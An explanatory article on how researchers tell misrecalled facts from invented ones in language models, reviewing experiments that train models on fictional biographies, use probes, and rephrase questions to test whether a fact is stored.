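# Experiments with invented people and facts: telling misremembering from invention in language models

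## Why is a misremembered fact hard to tell from an invented one?

A large language model, such as the kind that runs ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce falsehoods in the same fluent tone, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Some of these falsehoods concern facts that the model learned in training but failed to produce, while others are guesses that aren't based on anything it learned. To tell the two apart, researchers train models on people and facts they invented, so that they know exactly what was in each model's training data.

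Wrong answers about a real dissertation show why researchers run experiments with invented people and facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. A DeepSeek model gave one title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005. A Llama model gave a different title and placed it at MIT in 2007. ChatGPT correctly named Carnegie Mellon, but all three models gave the wrong title and the wrong year. The dissertation dates from 2001.

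A model could wrongly answer "Harvard" when asked where Kalai studied for at least four reasons. The training text may not have included the fact. It may have included the fact, but training left no lasting trace of it. The model may have stored the fact, but this question doesn't bring it out. Or the model may have been able to answer correctly earlier, before later training on other material damaged the fact. The user sees the same answer in every case, but the fixes differ. A developer can add a missing fact to the training text, but adding it again may be wasted effort if the model already stores it and the question doesn't bring it out.

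### How a model holds a fact

A model consists of parameters, usually billions of numbers, that together determine its output. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a computer runs through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This is called next-token prediction, and no step in it stores facts as separate entries. Training on a sentence about Kalai's doctorate makes "Carnegie" slightly more likely after certain words, but the parameters that change are also used for countless other sentences, so nobody can look up Kalai in the model.

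Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. It is part of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage often encourages guessing, because most of the tests that developers try to do well on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

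The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens already written:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If a model gives "Carnegie" a probability of 0.40, and then gives "Mellon" 0.99 after "Carnegie", the answer "Carnegie Mellon" has a probability of about 0.40. Researchers commonly treat this number as the model's confidence. They call a model calibrated if about 40% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.40 are correct. Pretrained models are often close to calibrated, but post-training can make their calibration worse.

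A model's confidence does not by itself show whether a wrong answer is misremembered or invented, because a model can be confidently wrong about a fact it has stored. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collects cases of this. Each case meets three conditions: the model can give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one to the prompt at hand, and its certainty in the wrong one exceeds a set threshold.

Almost all current language models are stacks of attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, so the word after "studied at" can depend on a name several sentences back. Feed-forward layers transform the information at each position separately. After each layer, the model's internal state at each position is a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such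 as whether a proposed answer is correct. Because a probe uses the internal state rather than the words the model produces, it can detect information that never reaches the output.

### Where the line runs

A model has stored a fact if someone can recover it from the model's parameters with at least one prompt or measurement, including a probe. Misrecall is a wrong answer about a stored fact. Invention is a specific answer given when the model has stored no such fact, even if the fact appeared in its training text.

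If the model has stored Kalai's university but fails to retrieve it when asked, the wrong answer "Harvard" is a misrecall, specifically an extraction failure. If no training text mentioned the university, "Harvard" is an invention. Later training can also damage a stored fact. A wrong answer is still a misrecall as long as some prompt or probe can recover the fact, but once the fact is completely lost, a wrong answer is an invention, even though the model used to store the fact.

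A fact can appear in the training text without the model storing it. By the definitions above, a wrong answer about such a fact is an invention, since the model had nothing to misremember, but researchers do not agree on this. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the training text contained the correct fact (Type A), an incorrect version of it or one taken out of context (Type B), or neither (Type C). It describes Type A errors as incorrect recollection, so it counts a wrong answer as misremembering even if the model never stored the fact. In a case study very close to the Kalai example, Ravichander and colleagues took 500 cases in which Llama and OLMo models named the wrong university for a US senator, and found that the correct one was commonly present in a large public web corpus. Where it was present, they classify the error as Type A. Under a definition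 based on storage, the error could still be an invention, because it remains to be shown that the models stored what the corpus contained.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, separate the cases using two sets, the training data and the knowledge the model actually learned from it. A fact can be in the training data but not in the learned knowledge, or it can be in neither. This is the clearest notation for the problem, though it assumes that someone can list what is in both sets.

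There is still good reason to separate the two errors by whether the model stored the fact, because that determines whether a better prompt could fix the error without supplying new information. The drawback is that the classification depends on how storage is tested. If a better probe or a different wording later recovers the fact, an error first classed as invention can turn out to be misremembering.

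Sorting errors by their content does not separate misremembered facts from invented ones. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "factual recall error" from a "fabricated entity" and a "fictional attribution", but a wrong university for a real person would normally count as a recall error regardless of what the model had stored. Xu, Hu and colleagues made their training examples by instructing GPT-4o to alter correct answers, so even the "recall errors" among them did not result from a failure of recall.

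### Why ordinary models do not settle the matter

For most models, it is impossible to search the training text for the fact to see whether it was misremembered or invented. Where a search is possible, it is less conclusive than it sounds.

The size of a model's training text is a smaller obstacle than lack of access to it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports 15.6 trillion tokens of training text for Llama 3, a model from 2024, and growth from 7 to 18 trillion tokens in another model family. Software can search text on that scale, but researchers usually don't have the text. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models and found that training data was among the topics on which the companies reveal least. The average score fell from 58 out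 of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The makers of the Llama models had not released their training data, so Ravichander and colleagues had to use the public web corpus as a stand-in for their senator study. A fact's presence in that corpus is only indirect evidence that Llama's training text contained it.

Even when the training data are open, a fact can be hard to find because it can be worded in many ways. A web page can state that Kalai "received a PhD from Carnegie Mellon", list the name under a heading for that year's doctorates, or merely thank a supervisor who taught there. A search for one phrasing misses the others, and Ravichander and colleagues concede that a fact may be present only by implication. The number of exposures, or times the fact appears in the training text, is therefore uncertain for nearly every real person.

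Correct answers are ambiguous too. The test question and its answer may have been in the training text, in which case the model only has to continue a familiar string. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. The answer may also be a lucky guess. A model that names Stanford for every American computer scientist will be right fairly often without having learned anything about any of them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test large commercial models on facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and likewise warn that a correct answer can come from inference or educated guessing.

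### Asking the same question ten times

The remaining option is to watch the model's behaviour. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi and colleagues (2024) separated errors caused by missing knowledge from errors a model makes despite having the knowledge. They judged what the model knew using both greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

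The most careful version of the idea comes from Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. Their re-elicitation test starts from a question that a model has answered wrongly. They put the question again in other words that add no hint, vary the instruction that accompanies it, and vary the decoding settings. Then they assign one of three labels:

- The error is a semantic illusion if at least one variant gets a correct answer.
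- It is a confabulation if every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt.
- It is expressed uncertainty if no answer is correct but at least one admits to not knowing.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they tend to answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is the clinical term for the false accounts that some patients fill gaps in memory with.

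Kim and colleagues applied the test to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia and short factual questions with up to 30 paraphrases of each. About ten paraphrases were enough to produce labels that agreed well with those from the full set (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.8). The researchers also checked whether the paraphrases added information by comparing the probability of the correct answer given the paraphrase with its probability given the original question. The difference centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations.

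Of the wrong answers, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4%, expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, and semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%. So the models would withhold most of the confabulations under at least one variant when invited to admit uncertainty, which suggests that whether a model invents an answer depends on its instructions as well as its memory.

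Few researchers run such a test. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting it as distinct from estimating uncertainty. They looked more closely at the 31 papers that defined hallucination as a factual error, confident or not, and either distinguished it from uncertainty or used uncertainty as a sign of it. Of these, 14 concluded that the model needed outside knowledge or retraining for at least some of its errors, but most of the 14 had never tried rephrasing the question. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 95.8% thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but 16.7% said their own work did so. Most (79.2%) considered the difference between lacking a fact and misapplying it among the most important dimensions of the subject.

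A semantic illusion looks like a misrecall, but the test reports one whenever a model gives at least one correct answer, which can happen by luck. In the median case the models answered only 17% (Gemma) or 13% (Llama) of the paraphrases correctly. If a model has no information about a person but has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the right university, it will guess correctly at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, and the test will report a semantic illusion. This doesn't estimate the error in the published shares, because many trivia answers are harder to guess and answers to paraphrases are not independent. But the test needs a known rate of lucky guesses to be reliable, and nobody has one for real facts.

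Kim and colleagues point out that confabulation is the less certain label. Testing more prompt variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is only an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach. They write that one cannot verify from outside the model whether a fact that no prompt reaches is stored but unretrievable or was absent from training. They therefore use the same label for facts that the training text lacked and facts that the model "underlearned".

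Experiments with probes suggest that a model can repeatedly fail to produce a fact it has stored, so repeated failure doesn't prove that the fact is absent. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They measured knowledge by how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one when the two were paired, and they compared scores from the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe on its internal state. Measured knowledge was higher with the probe in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The study used only one wording per question, so paraphrases might have elicited some of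 these answers.

### What known exposure adds

Most of the experiments use datasets of invented biographies. For example, a researcher makes up a person, picks the person's university at random from a list of 200, and writes every sentence in which the two appear together. If the researcher leaves the person out of the training text, any university the model names is an invention, and nobody has to search the text to confirm it. If the person is included, the researcher knows how many times the model saw the fact and in what words. The researcher can also keep the test question out of the training text, so that the model can't copy a correct answer. Because the university was picked at random, a guess has a one in 200 chance of being right. Asking the same question before and after a further round of training shows whether that round made the model's answers worse.

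Even when researchers know that a fact was in the training data, they need paraphrases or a probe to test whether the model stored it but fails to produce it. With invented people, they can use the same tests on a control group that was left out of training, where any success must be guesswork. A higher score for the people included in training is evidence that the model stored facts about them.

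## How does an experiment with invented people work?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced bioS, a dataset that many later experiments copy or adapt. It contains short biographies of 100,000 invented people. To make a person, a program picks a first, middle and last name from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000 English names, and picks again if someone already has that full name. It then chooses a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, each at random from a fixed list. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is the location of the employer's headquarters.

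The program turns a profile into text by picking one of about 50 sentence templates for each attribute and filling in the value. For an invented person named Anya Briar Forger, the birthplace sentence is "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ" with one template and "She originated from Princeton, NJ" with another. A biography has six such sentences, about 73 tokens in all. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first sentence.

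| Attribute | Possible values | Sentence templates | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 46 | 0.0015% |
| Birth city | 200 | 49 | 0.5% |
| University | 300 | 49 | 0.33% |
| Major | 100 | 52 | 1% |
| Employer | 263 | 47 | 0.38% |
| Work city | fixed by the employer | 48 | 13.7% |

The best guess for the work city is New York, where 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters.

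Allen-Zhu and Li train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, on these biographies and nothing else. Training goes through the whole set about 540 times. They write six questions for each person, one per attribute, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They fine-tune the model on the questions and answers for half of the people, then test it on the questions about the other half. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the true one exactly.

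### What each choice controls

With real people, a model can often infer an answer it never learned. A Swedish name makes a Swedish birthplace likely, and a degree from a music conservatory makes accounting an unlikely major. Choosing the invented facts at random removes these links. Forger's university has no connection with her name, birthplace or employer, so nothing in the other 99,999 biographies helps a model name it. If the model scores clearly above chance, it must have learned from the text about the people in question. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted bioS to follow learning over time. They call such facts atomic, meaning that no fact follows from any other. The work city in the original bioS is an exception, because a model can infer it from the employer.

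Random choice also produces some implausible details. One person has a birthday in 2088, and others may work for companies founded long after their own time. Allen-Zhu and Li did not fact-check these details because a model trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge that they could contradict. The names are ordinary, but the 100,000 people share 1,000 surnames, or about 100 people per surname, so a model needs the full name to tell them apart.

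The templates let researchers vary the wording of a fact without changing the number of exposures. In the basic version, all 540 or so exposures of Forger's birthplace use the same words. Allen-Zhu and Li made other versions with two or five differently worded biographies per person, and some with the sentences shuffled. They kept the length of training the same, so a model given five biographies per person is trained on each one only about 108 times. If it then answers more questions correctly, the varied wording is the reason. Varying the text this way is called knowledge augmentation, and it makes a large difference on bioS. A 2024 sequel in the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, has 50 templates for each of six attributes and allows any sentence order. This gives 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion, possible biographies per person, so even 1,000 exposures of a fact can each come from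 a differently worded biography.

The wording of the test has to differ from the wording in training. A model that has read the same sentence about Forger 540 times may be able to complete it without being able to answer a question about it. Testing with questions avoids this problem but requires fine-tuning, and Zucchet and colleagues wanted to measure knowledge at many points during training. Instead, they randomly divided the sentence templates into some for training and some for testing, with a different split for each person. The model therefore sees the test wording during training, but only in sentences about other people, so it can't fail because the wording is unfamiliar or succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

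Some researchers test models on wording they saw in training. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) describes a model trained on five versions of each biography, with the facts in different orders, and tested on the same five. A fact counts as recalled if the model gives the exact value in at least four of the five. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar measure for 10,000 invented people, in which the model continues a partial biography. These tests can show that a model has stored a fact, but the model might still fail to give that fact when asked a question.

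### Seen and unseen people

In bioS, the model trains on everyone's biography, but on questions about only half of the people. A high score on those questions shows little more than that the model has learned to produce answers in the right form, since it may have memorised each answer. The model has seen no questions about the other half, so a correct answer about one of these people has to come from the biography. This half is therefore used to measure extraction.

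Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, included people whom the model had never read about, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not. They made 20,000 profiles and used 10,000 of them in pretraining, with 50 templates for each person. They then trained the model on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of these people. They kept the questions about the other 5,000 out of training and compared those people with 5,000 unseen people.

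The comparison is fair only if the two groups have similar names. If all the unseen people had unusual surnames, a model could learn to say "I don't know" to unusual surnames and appear to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Wang and colleagues therefore matched the names of the unseen people to the distribution of names among the seen. This is easy with lists like those of bioS, which allow 160 million full names. Wang and colleagues also trained models to abstain on some unseen people and tested them on others, so that a model couldn't pass by memorising which names to refuse.

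### The no-knowledge baseline

Zucchet and colleagues define the no-knowledge baseline as the best score a model can get if it has learned how common each value is but nothing about individuals. When the score is the share of correct answers, such a model does best by always giving the most common value, which yields the percentages in the table above.

Zucchet and colleagues mostly use a finer measure, the loss. For a single fact, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct value, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. A model without knowledge of individuals does best by giving each value v a probability equal to its frequency p(v). Its average loss is then the entropy of the values:

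H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

For 300 equally common universities, H is ln 300, or about 5.70. A model with a lower average loss must have learned something about particular people. The loss can fall before any of the model's answers change. If training raises the probability the model gives Forger's university from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30, the loss for that fact drops to about 3.40, but the model may still rank another university first.

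The baseline depends on what counts as a correct answer. In some measurements, Allen-Zhu and Li score only the first token of a value. A model can then get 37% of the universities right without knowing anything about the people, by always choosing the most common first token, presumably because so many of the names begin with "University".

The baseline calculated from the frequencies also depends on the attributes being independent of the names. Wang and colleagues link the two in some experiments. The surname determines an attribute's value with probability ρ, and otherwise the value is random. Suppose people were assigned to 300 universities this way, with ρ = 0.9. A model that had learned only which surname goes with which university would answer correctly for about 90% of people it had never seen, while the baseline calculated from the frequencies would still be about 0.3%. The score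 on unseen people with matching names is a better baseline here.

### Separating extraction failures from missing storage

A hypothetical example shows how the comparison works. Suppose there are 300 universities and a model correctly completes 95% of training-like sentences about where seen people studied. When asked held-out questions about the same people, it names the right university only 40% of the time. Guessing succeeds about 0.3% of the time, so luck barely affects either number. The shortfall on the questions is 60 points, which divides as follows:

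- extraction failures: 95 − 40 = 55 points
- missing storage: 100 − 95 = 5 points

If the model always names some university, the 55 points are misrecalls and the 5 points are inventions.

The subtraction assumes that the model can complete the sentence for every fact it gives in answer to a question, which may not be true. If 2 of the 40 points come from facts that the model gives only in answer to the question, the model has stored 97% of the facts, and the split becomes 57 and 3. Researchers can check for this by comparing the results of the two tests fact by fact, not just the totals.

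The subtraction also assumes that a fact is missing whenever the model fails to complete it. Gekhman and colleagues' probes give reason to doubt this, because they detected facts that the models never produced. The 5 points are therefore best read as an upper limit on missing storage. Fine-tuning on questions can also damage stored facts. If researchers run the completion test only before fine-tuning, they will count facts lost during fine-tuning as extraction failures, so they should run it again afterwards.

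Luck matters more for attributes with a common value. Suppose the same scores, 95% and 40%, were for the work city, and that the model answers "New York" whenever it can't produce the fact. If s is the share of facts that it really produces, then

score = s + (1 − s) × 0.137

Solving for s turns the 95% into 94.2% and the 40% into 30.5%. The extraction failures then come to almost 64 points.

The most awkward assumption is that the model uses the person's name to complete a sentence. In the basic version of bioS, the text before the university already gives the birth date and birth city. There are over 13 million combinations of the two and only 100,000 people, so the combination identifies more than 99% of the people without the name. A model could learn to connect MIT with Anya Briar Forger's birth date and birth city but never with her name, which Allen-Zhu and Li call "flawed logic".

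The fact still counts as stored under the definition used here, since some prompt recovers it, and the figure of 55 points still holds. But rewording a question that contains only the name wouldn't help, because the question would still lack the details that the model relies on. To learn whether the fact is attached to the person, researchers have to test with a prompt that gives the name and no other attributes.

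### Four designs

Training a model from scratch, as Allen-Zhu and Li do, gives the researcher the most control. The researcher knows every sentence in the training data, and the models are small enough to train many times with one thing changed. The model of Zucchet and colleagues, for example, has eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. However, such a model is trained only on stilted biographies. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) object in *FictionalQA* that filling in templates produces text that is more artificial and formulaic than the text models are normally trained on.

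Allen-Zhu and Li partly addressed this objection with a second dataset, bioR, for which a Llama model rewrote the profiles as more natural biographies. The model also added details that were in no profile, such as a husband and three children for one person and an internship in a senator's office for another. The researchers therefore control only the six attributes in these biographies.

In a second design, researchers continue training an existing model. Wang and colleagues did this with SmolLM2, a model of 1.7 billion parameters, and also trained their own from scratch. An existing model already writes fluent English, which makes the experiment more realistic, but it also has knowledge that the researchers can't list. The new facts must therefore be ones that could not have been in its earlier training data.

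Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-4o to invent events, along with people and places, and to describe each event in several styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They asked GPT-4o each question twice, once with the relevant document and once "blind", without it. Their multiple-choice tests use only questions that GPT-4o could not answer blind. This removes questions that can be answered with common sense, which bioS avoids automatically by choosing its facts at random.

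Kirchenbauer and colleagues continued training Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. When invented documents made up 50% or 100% of the training text, the models appeared to memorise them word for word. Even at 5%, some results suggested that the models might be relying on the general character of the invented documents instead of individual facts. This is a reason to hold back some events entirely as a control group, as the researchers did in one of their training splits.

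A researcher can also plant invented facts in a large corpus before pretraining begins. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of mostly ordinary English text. They inserted biographies, among other texts, with nine attributes such as a nationality, a birthday and a random identifier too long to guess. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though smaller sets used only some of these counts. The texts assigned to appear 0 times serve as unseen controls. Before inserting anything, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted material. They also trained a second version of each main model on the same corpus without the insertions.

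All the inserted texts together make up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, so the model learns the invented facts under nearly normal conditions. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a large open model, describes a similar but smaller experiment with 100 fictional events and 15 documents about each. Planting facts is expensive, and researchers have to choose them before training starts. In the *Hubble* biographies, names depend on nationality. This makes the biographies more realistic, but it also lets a model guess nationalities from names, so the controls are needed to show how often it guesses correctly.

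The simplest design requires no training. Researchers make up names and ask an existing model about them. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 3,000 such questions, such as who the chief executive of "Dalete Systems" is, and counted every specific answer as a hallucination. This works with any model that accepts questions, including commercial ones. But it has no comparison group of people the model saw in training, so it can measure invention and abstention but not storage, extraction or later damage. It also depends on the names being new to the model.

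### Checking that a made-up name is new

Lu and colleagues assembled their names from lists of parts and looked them up in Wikipedia and in Wikidata, a database of facts. They found no match or near match for 2,995 of the 3,000 questions. The five exceptions were all about superheroes, such as "Captain Lake". But these checks cover only what is notable enough for an encyclopedia. One question is about the father of "Emily Brown", a name that many real people have and must appear on many web pages. Lu and colleagues accept that their questions are likely gaps in a model's knowledge, and that they have not proved every name absent from pretraining.

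When the training text is public, researchers can search it for the names directly. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, studied the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text. They had another language model replace real names with invented ones of a similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for an Australian cyclist. They then searched the Pile with infini-gram, a tool that counts how often an exact string of words occurs in a very large text collection. For each type of fact, they checked 500 real names and 500 invented ones. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training portion of the Pile, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times.

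Despite this large difference, some made-up names do appear in the training text. Where the median is 2, at least half of the made-up names checked appear twice or more. Srinivas and colleagues did not check every name, and they acknowledge that this contamination may have affected their results. An exact match doesn't prove that the model learned anything relevant, since the text may mention a different person with the same name and give no birthplace. In an experiment about one attribute, such as birthplace, the researcher would need to read the matching passages as well as count them.

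When the training text is not public, even this check is impossible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses statements about made-up cities, drugs and words, such as "the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates." A program generated the names by imitating which letters tend to follow each other in real ones. The dataset's makers then compared the place names with a geographic database, the drugs and diseases with biomedical sources, and the words with English word lists. They also searched the web for the places and the medical terms.

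Dies and colleagues nevertheless write that they cannot guarantee that every made-up string is absent from pretraining, because the training text cannot be fully inspected. They treat the statements as deliberately unfamiliar and do not claim to test whether they are absent from the training data. The same limit applies to any experiment of this kind on a closed model. It weakens claims about a single name more than claims about thousands, since a few accidental matches would hardly change an average.

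### Why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause

Even with full control of the training text, a single wrong answer is hard to interpret. The values in bioS come from closed lists, and each of the 300 universities is assigned to about 333 people, so a model has many chances to learn the universities' names. When it gets Forger's university wrong, it will usually name another real one from the list. The answer looks the same whether the model stored "MIT" and failed to produce it or stored nothing and guessed. Making up the values wouldn't change this. The birth cities in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* are fictional, such as "Cindyborough, AL", but they also come from a list of 200 names that are repeated throughout the training text.

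Researchers are reluctant to give up closed lists because they make answers easy to score and the no-knowledge baseline easy to calculate. With open-ended attributes, wrong answers vary more. Lu and colleagues found that models asked about made-up stars and landmarks gave real values of the right type, such as the constellation Scorpius or the United States. A model asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems answered "Golan Vekstein", apparently a made-up name.

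A nonexistent name doesn't prove that the model had nothing stored. Lu and colleagues also asked about real people, and when asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, a model answered "Salomon Menuhin". They know of no public figure with that name. Menuhin was famous, so the model may well have stored his father's real name and failed to produce it.

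## When is a fact stored but out of a question's reach?

A language model can learn to recite a biography almost perfectly and still be unable to say where the person went to university. Allen-Zhu and Li reported this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, using the basic version of bioS, which has one fixed-order biography per person. After pretraining, the model predicted the words stating each person's attributes from the preceding text with well over 99% accuracy. Fine-tuning could then teach it nearly all the answers to questions about half of the people, but on questions about the other half, its accuracy averaged only 9.7% across the six attributes.

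The birth date inflates even that score because it always comes straight after the name. The model got 33% of the birth dates right, which adds 5.5 points to the average. The other five attributes together add only 4.2 points, compared with a no-knowledge baseline of about 2.7 points.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried several ways of raising the score, but none solved the problem. They increased the model from 124 million to 682 million parameters, almost 7,000 per person, and the training from about 540 passes through the biographies to 1,350. They fine-tuned all the parameters at several learning rates, and also tried LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. They repeated the experiment on the more natural bioR biographies with a 302-million-parameter model. LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning, but it should have done much better if fine-tuning had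 simply erased the facts, because LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged.

Changing the pretraining text did help:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |
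| One, in the fixed order, with questions mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

Training was equally long in the first five rows, and there sentence order mattered more than wording. Shuffling each biography only once made results worse, presumably because each person still had only one text and the birth date no longer always followed the name.

### At which word does a fact become readable?

To find out why the wording matters, Allen-Zhu and Li trained two kinds of probe on the pretrained models. The first, P-probing, tests how early in a biography the model's internal state contains each attribute. It works as follows:

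1. Freeze the pretrained model, except for a very small adjustment to the layer that turns tokens into numbers.
2. Feed it a biography and stop just before each of the six attributes, for example after "Anya Briar Forger was born on".
3. At each stop, take the internal state from the last layer and train a linear classifier to predict all six attributes, including those that the text has not reached yet.

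If the classifier can predict Forger's employer right after the name, the model must have linked the employer to the name, because the text has given nothing else that identifies Forger. If it can predict the employer only after the text has also given the birth date, birth city, university and major, the model may need those details to recall the employer.

With one fixed biography per person, the classifier predicted the first token of the employer about 2% of the time, close to the no-knowledge baseline of 1.5%, until the word directly before the employer. There its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it predicted all six attributes almost perfectly from the first position tested.

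P-probing still relies on the wording of the biography, so the second method, Q-probing, leaves the biography out. The input is the person's full name between a start marker and an end marker, and the classifier uses the model's internal state at the end marker. Across the versions of the dataset, Q-probing accuracy closely followed the share of questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. When the classifier could not get an attribute from the name alone, fine-tuning usually failed to teach the model to get it from the name.

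These results fit how models are trained to predict the next token. If the sentences in a biography stay in a fixed order, the model can use the birth date and birth city to predict the university, so it gains little by linking the university to the name as well. When the order varies, only the name reliably comes before the university.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with a version of the dataset that grouped the sentences into three pairs, such as university and major. They shuffled the pairs but kept the order within each pair. The probe became much better at predicting the major once the text had stated the university, even though the biographies varied in other ways. The work city, which follows from the employer, shows the same effect in the ordinary dataset. Models fine-tuned on questions did worst on the work city when the employer always came first.

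A probe can miss information stored in a form it can't use. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also added trainable parameters inside the frozen model to let the probe combine information in more complicated ways. Accuracy did not rise significantly.

### The same sentence, moved down the page

The problem also appears beyond template biographies, with real documents and larger models. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on invented biographies and on the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles about 2023 films. They trained the models on the documents and on questions about some of them, then asked the models about the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 40.9% of questions about the first sentence of a film summary exactly right, but only 6.3% of those about the second.

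To rule out the possibility that later sentences simply contain harder facts, Saito and colleagues moved the first sentence of each document to the second, third, fourth or fifth position, training a new model each time. Accuracy on the same questions fell as the sentence moved down. The models had still memorised the documents. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token, was almost 1.00 on the full text, where 1.00 means no uncertainty. But perplexity on the moved sentence rose when the researchers removed the sentences that had preceded it in training, and it rose more when the sentence had been placed later.

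Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters did better at every position but still had the problem. Doubling the training time helped mainly with facts near the beginning. The most effective single remedy was to replace some input tokens with random ones during training, with the original text still as the prediction target, so that the model couldn't rely on any particular earlier word. This raised the average score on the film questions from 14.9% to 30.4% for the smallest model and from 31.7% to 46.2% for the largest.

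This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's account, because the facts became easier to extract even though the training left their wording unchanged and only made the preceding text less dependable.

### Well-described people help the others

If a model needed to see every fact in several wordings, it could answer few questions about people whose facts appear only once on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether varied text about some people could help a model answer questions about others. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to a "minority" of 100,000 people with one shuffled biography each. They pretrained the model on both groups, then fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only.

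With the celebrities in the training data, accuracy on questions about the minority rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the minority's biographies were unchanged and the model had trained on no questions about them. In the more natural bioR data, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probing showed that the minority's attributes had also become easier to read from their names, which fine-tuning on better questions would not explain. The celebrities had therefore changed how the model stored facts about other people.

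Adding Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies improved the model's English but did not solve the extraction problem. The celebrity biographies also helped less when the two groups' biographies were structured differently, for instance when only the celebrities' sentences were shuffled. Training on many pages about famous people may help a model answer questions about a real person mentioned once on a web page, but how much probably depends on how similar the pages are.

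### Why mixing in questions works

In the last row of the table, the biographies vary in neither wording nor order, yet the model answers 86.6% of the held-out questions correctly. The only change is that Allen-Zhu and Li trained it on the biographies and on questions about half of the people at the same time. With this mixed training on bioR, the model answered 77.7% correctly.

The model first learned the answers for the people whose questions were in training, and this helped it to memorise their biographies. It memorised the other people's biographies more slowly, and began to answer questions about them only after that. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers and then looks up the answers in the textbook. Their training mixture had four tokens of questions and answers for every token of biography, and a smaller share of questions worked less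 well.

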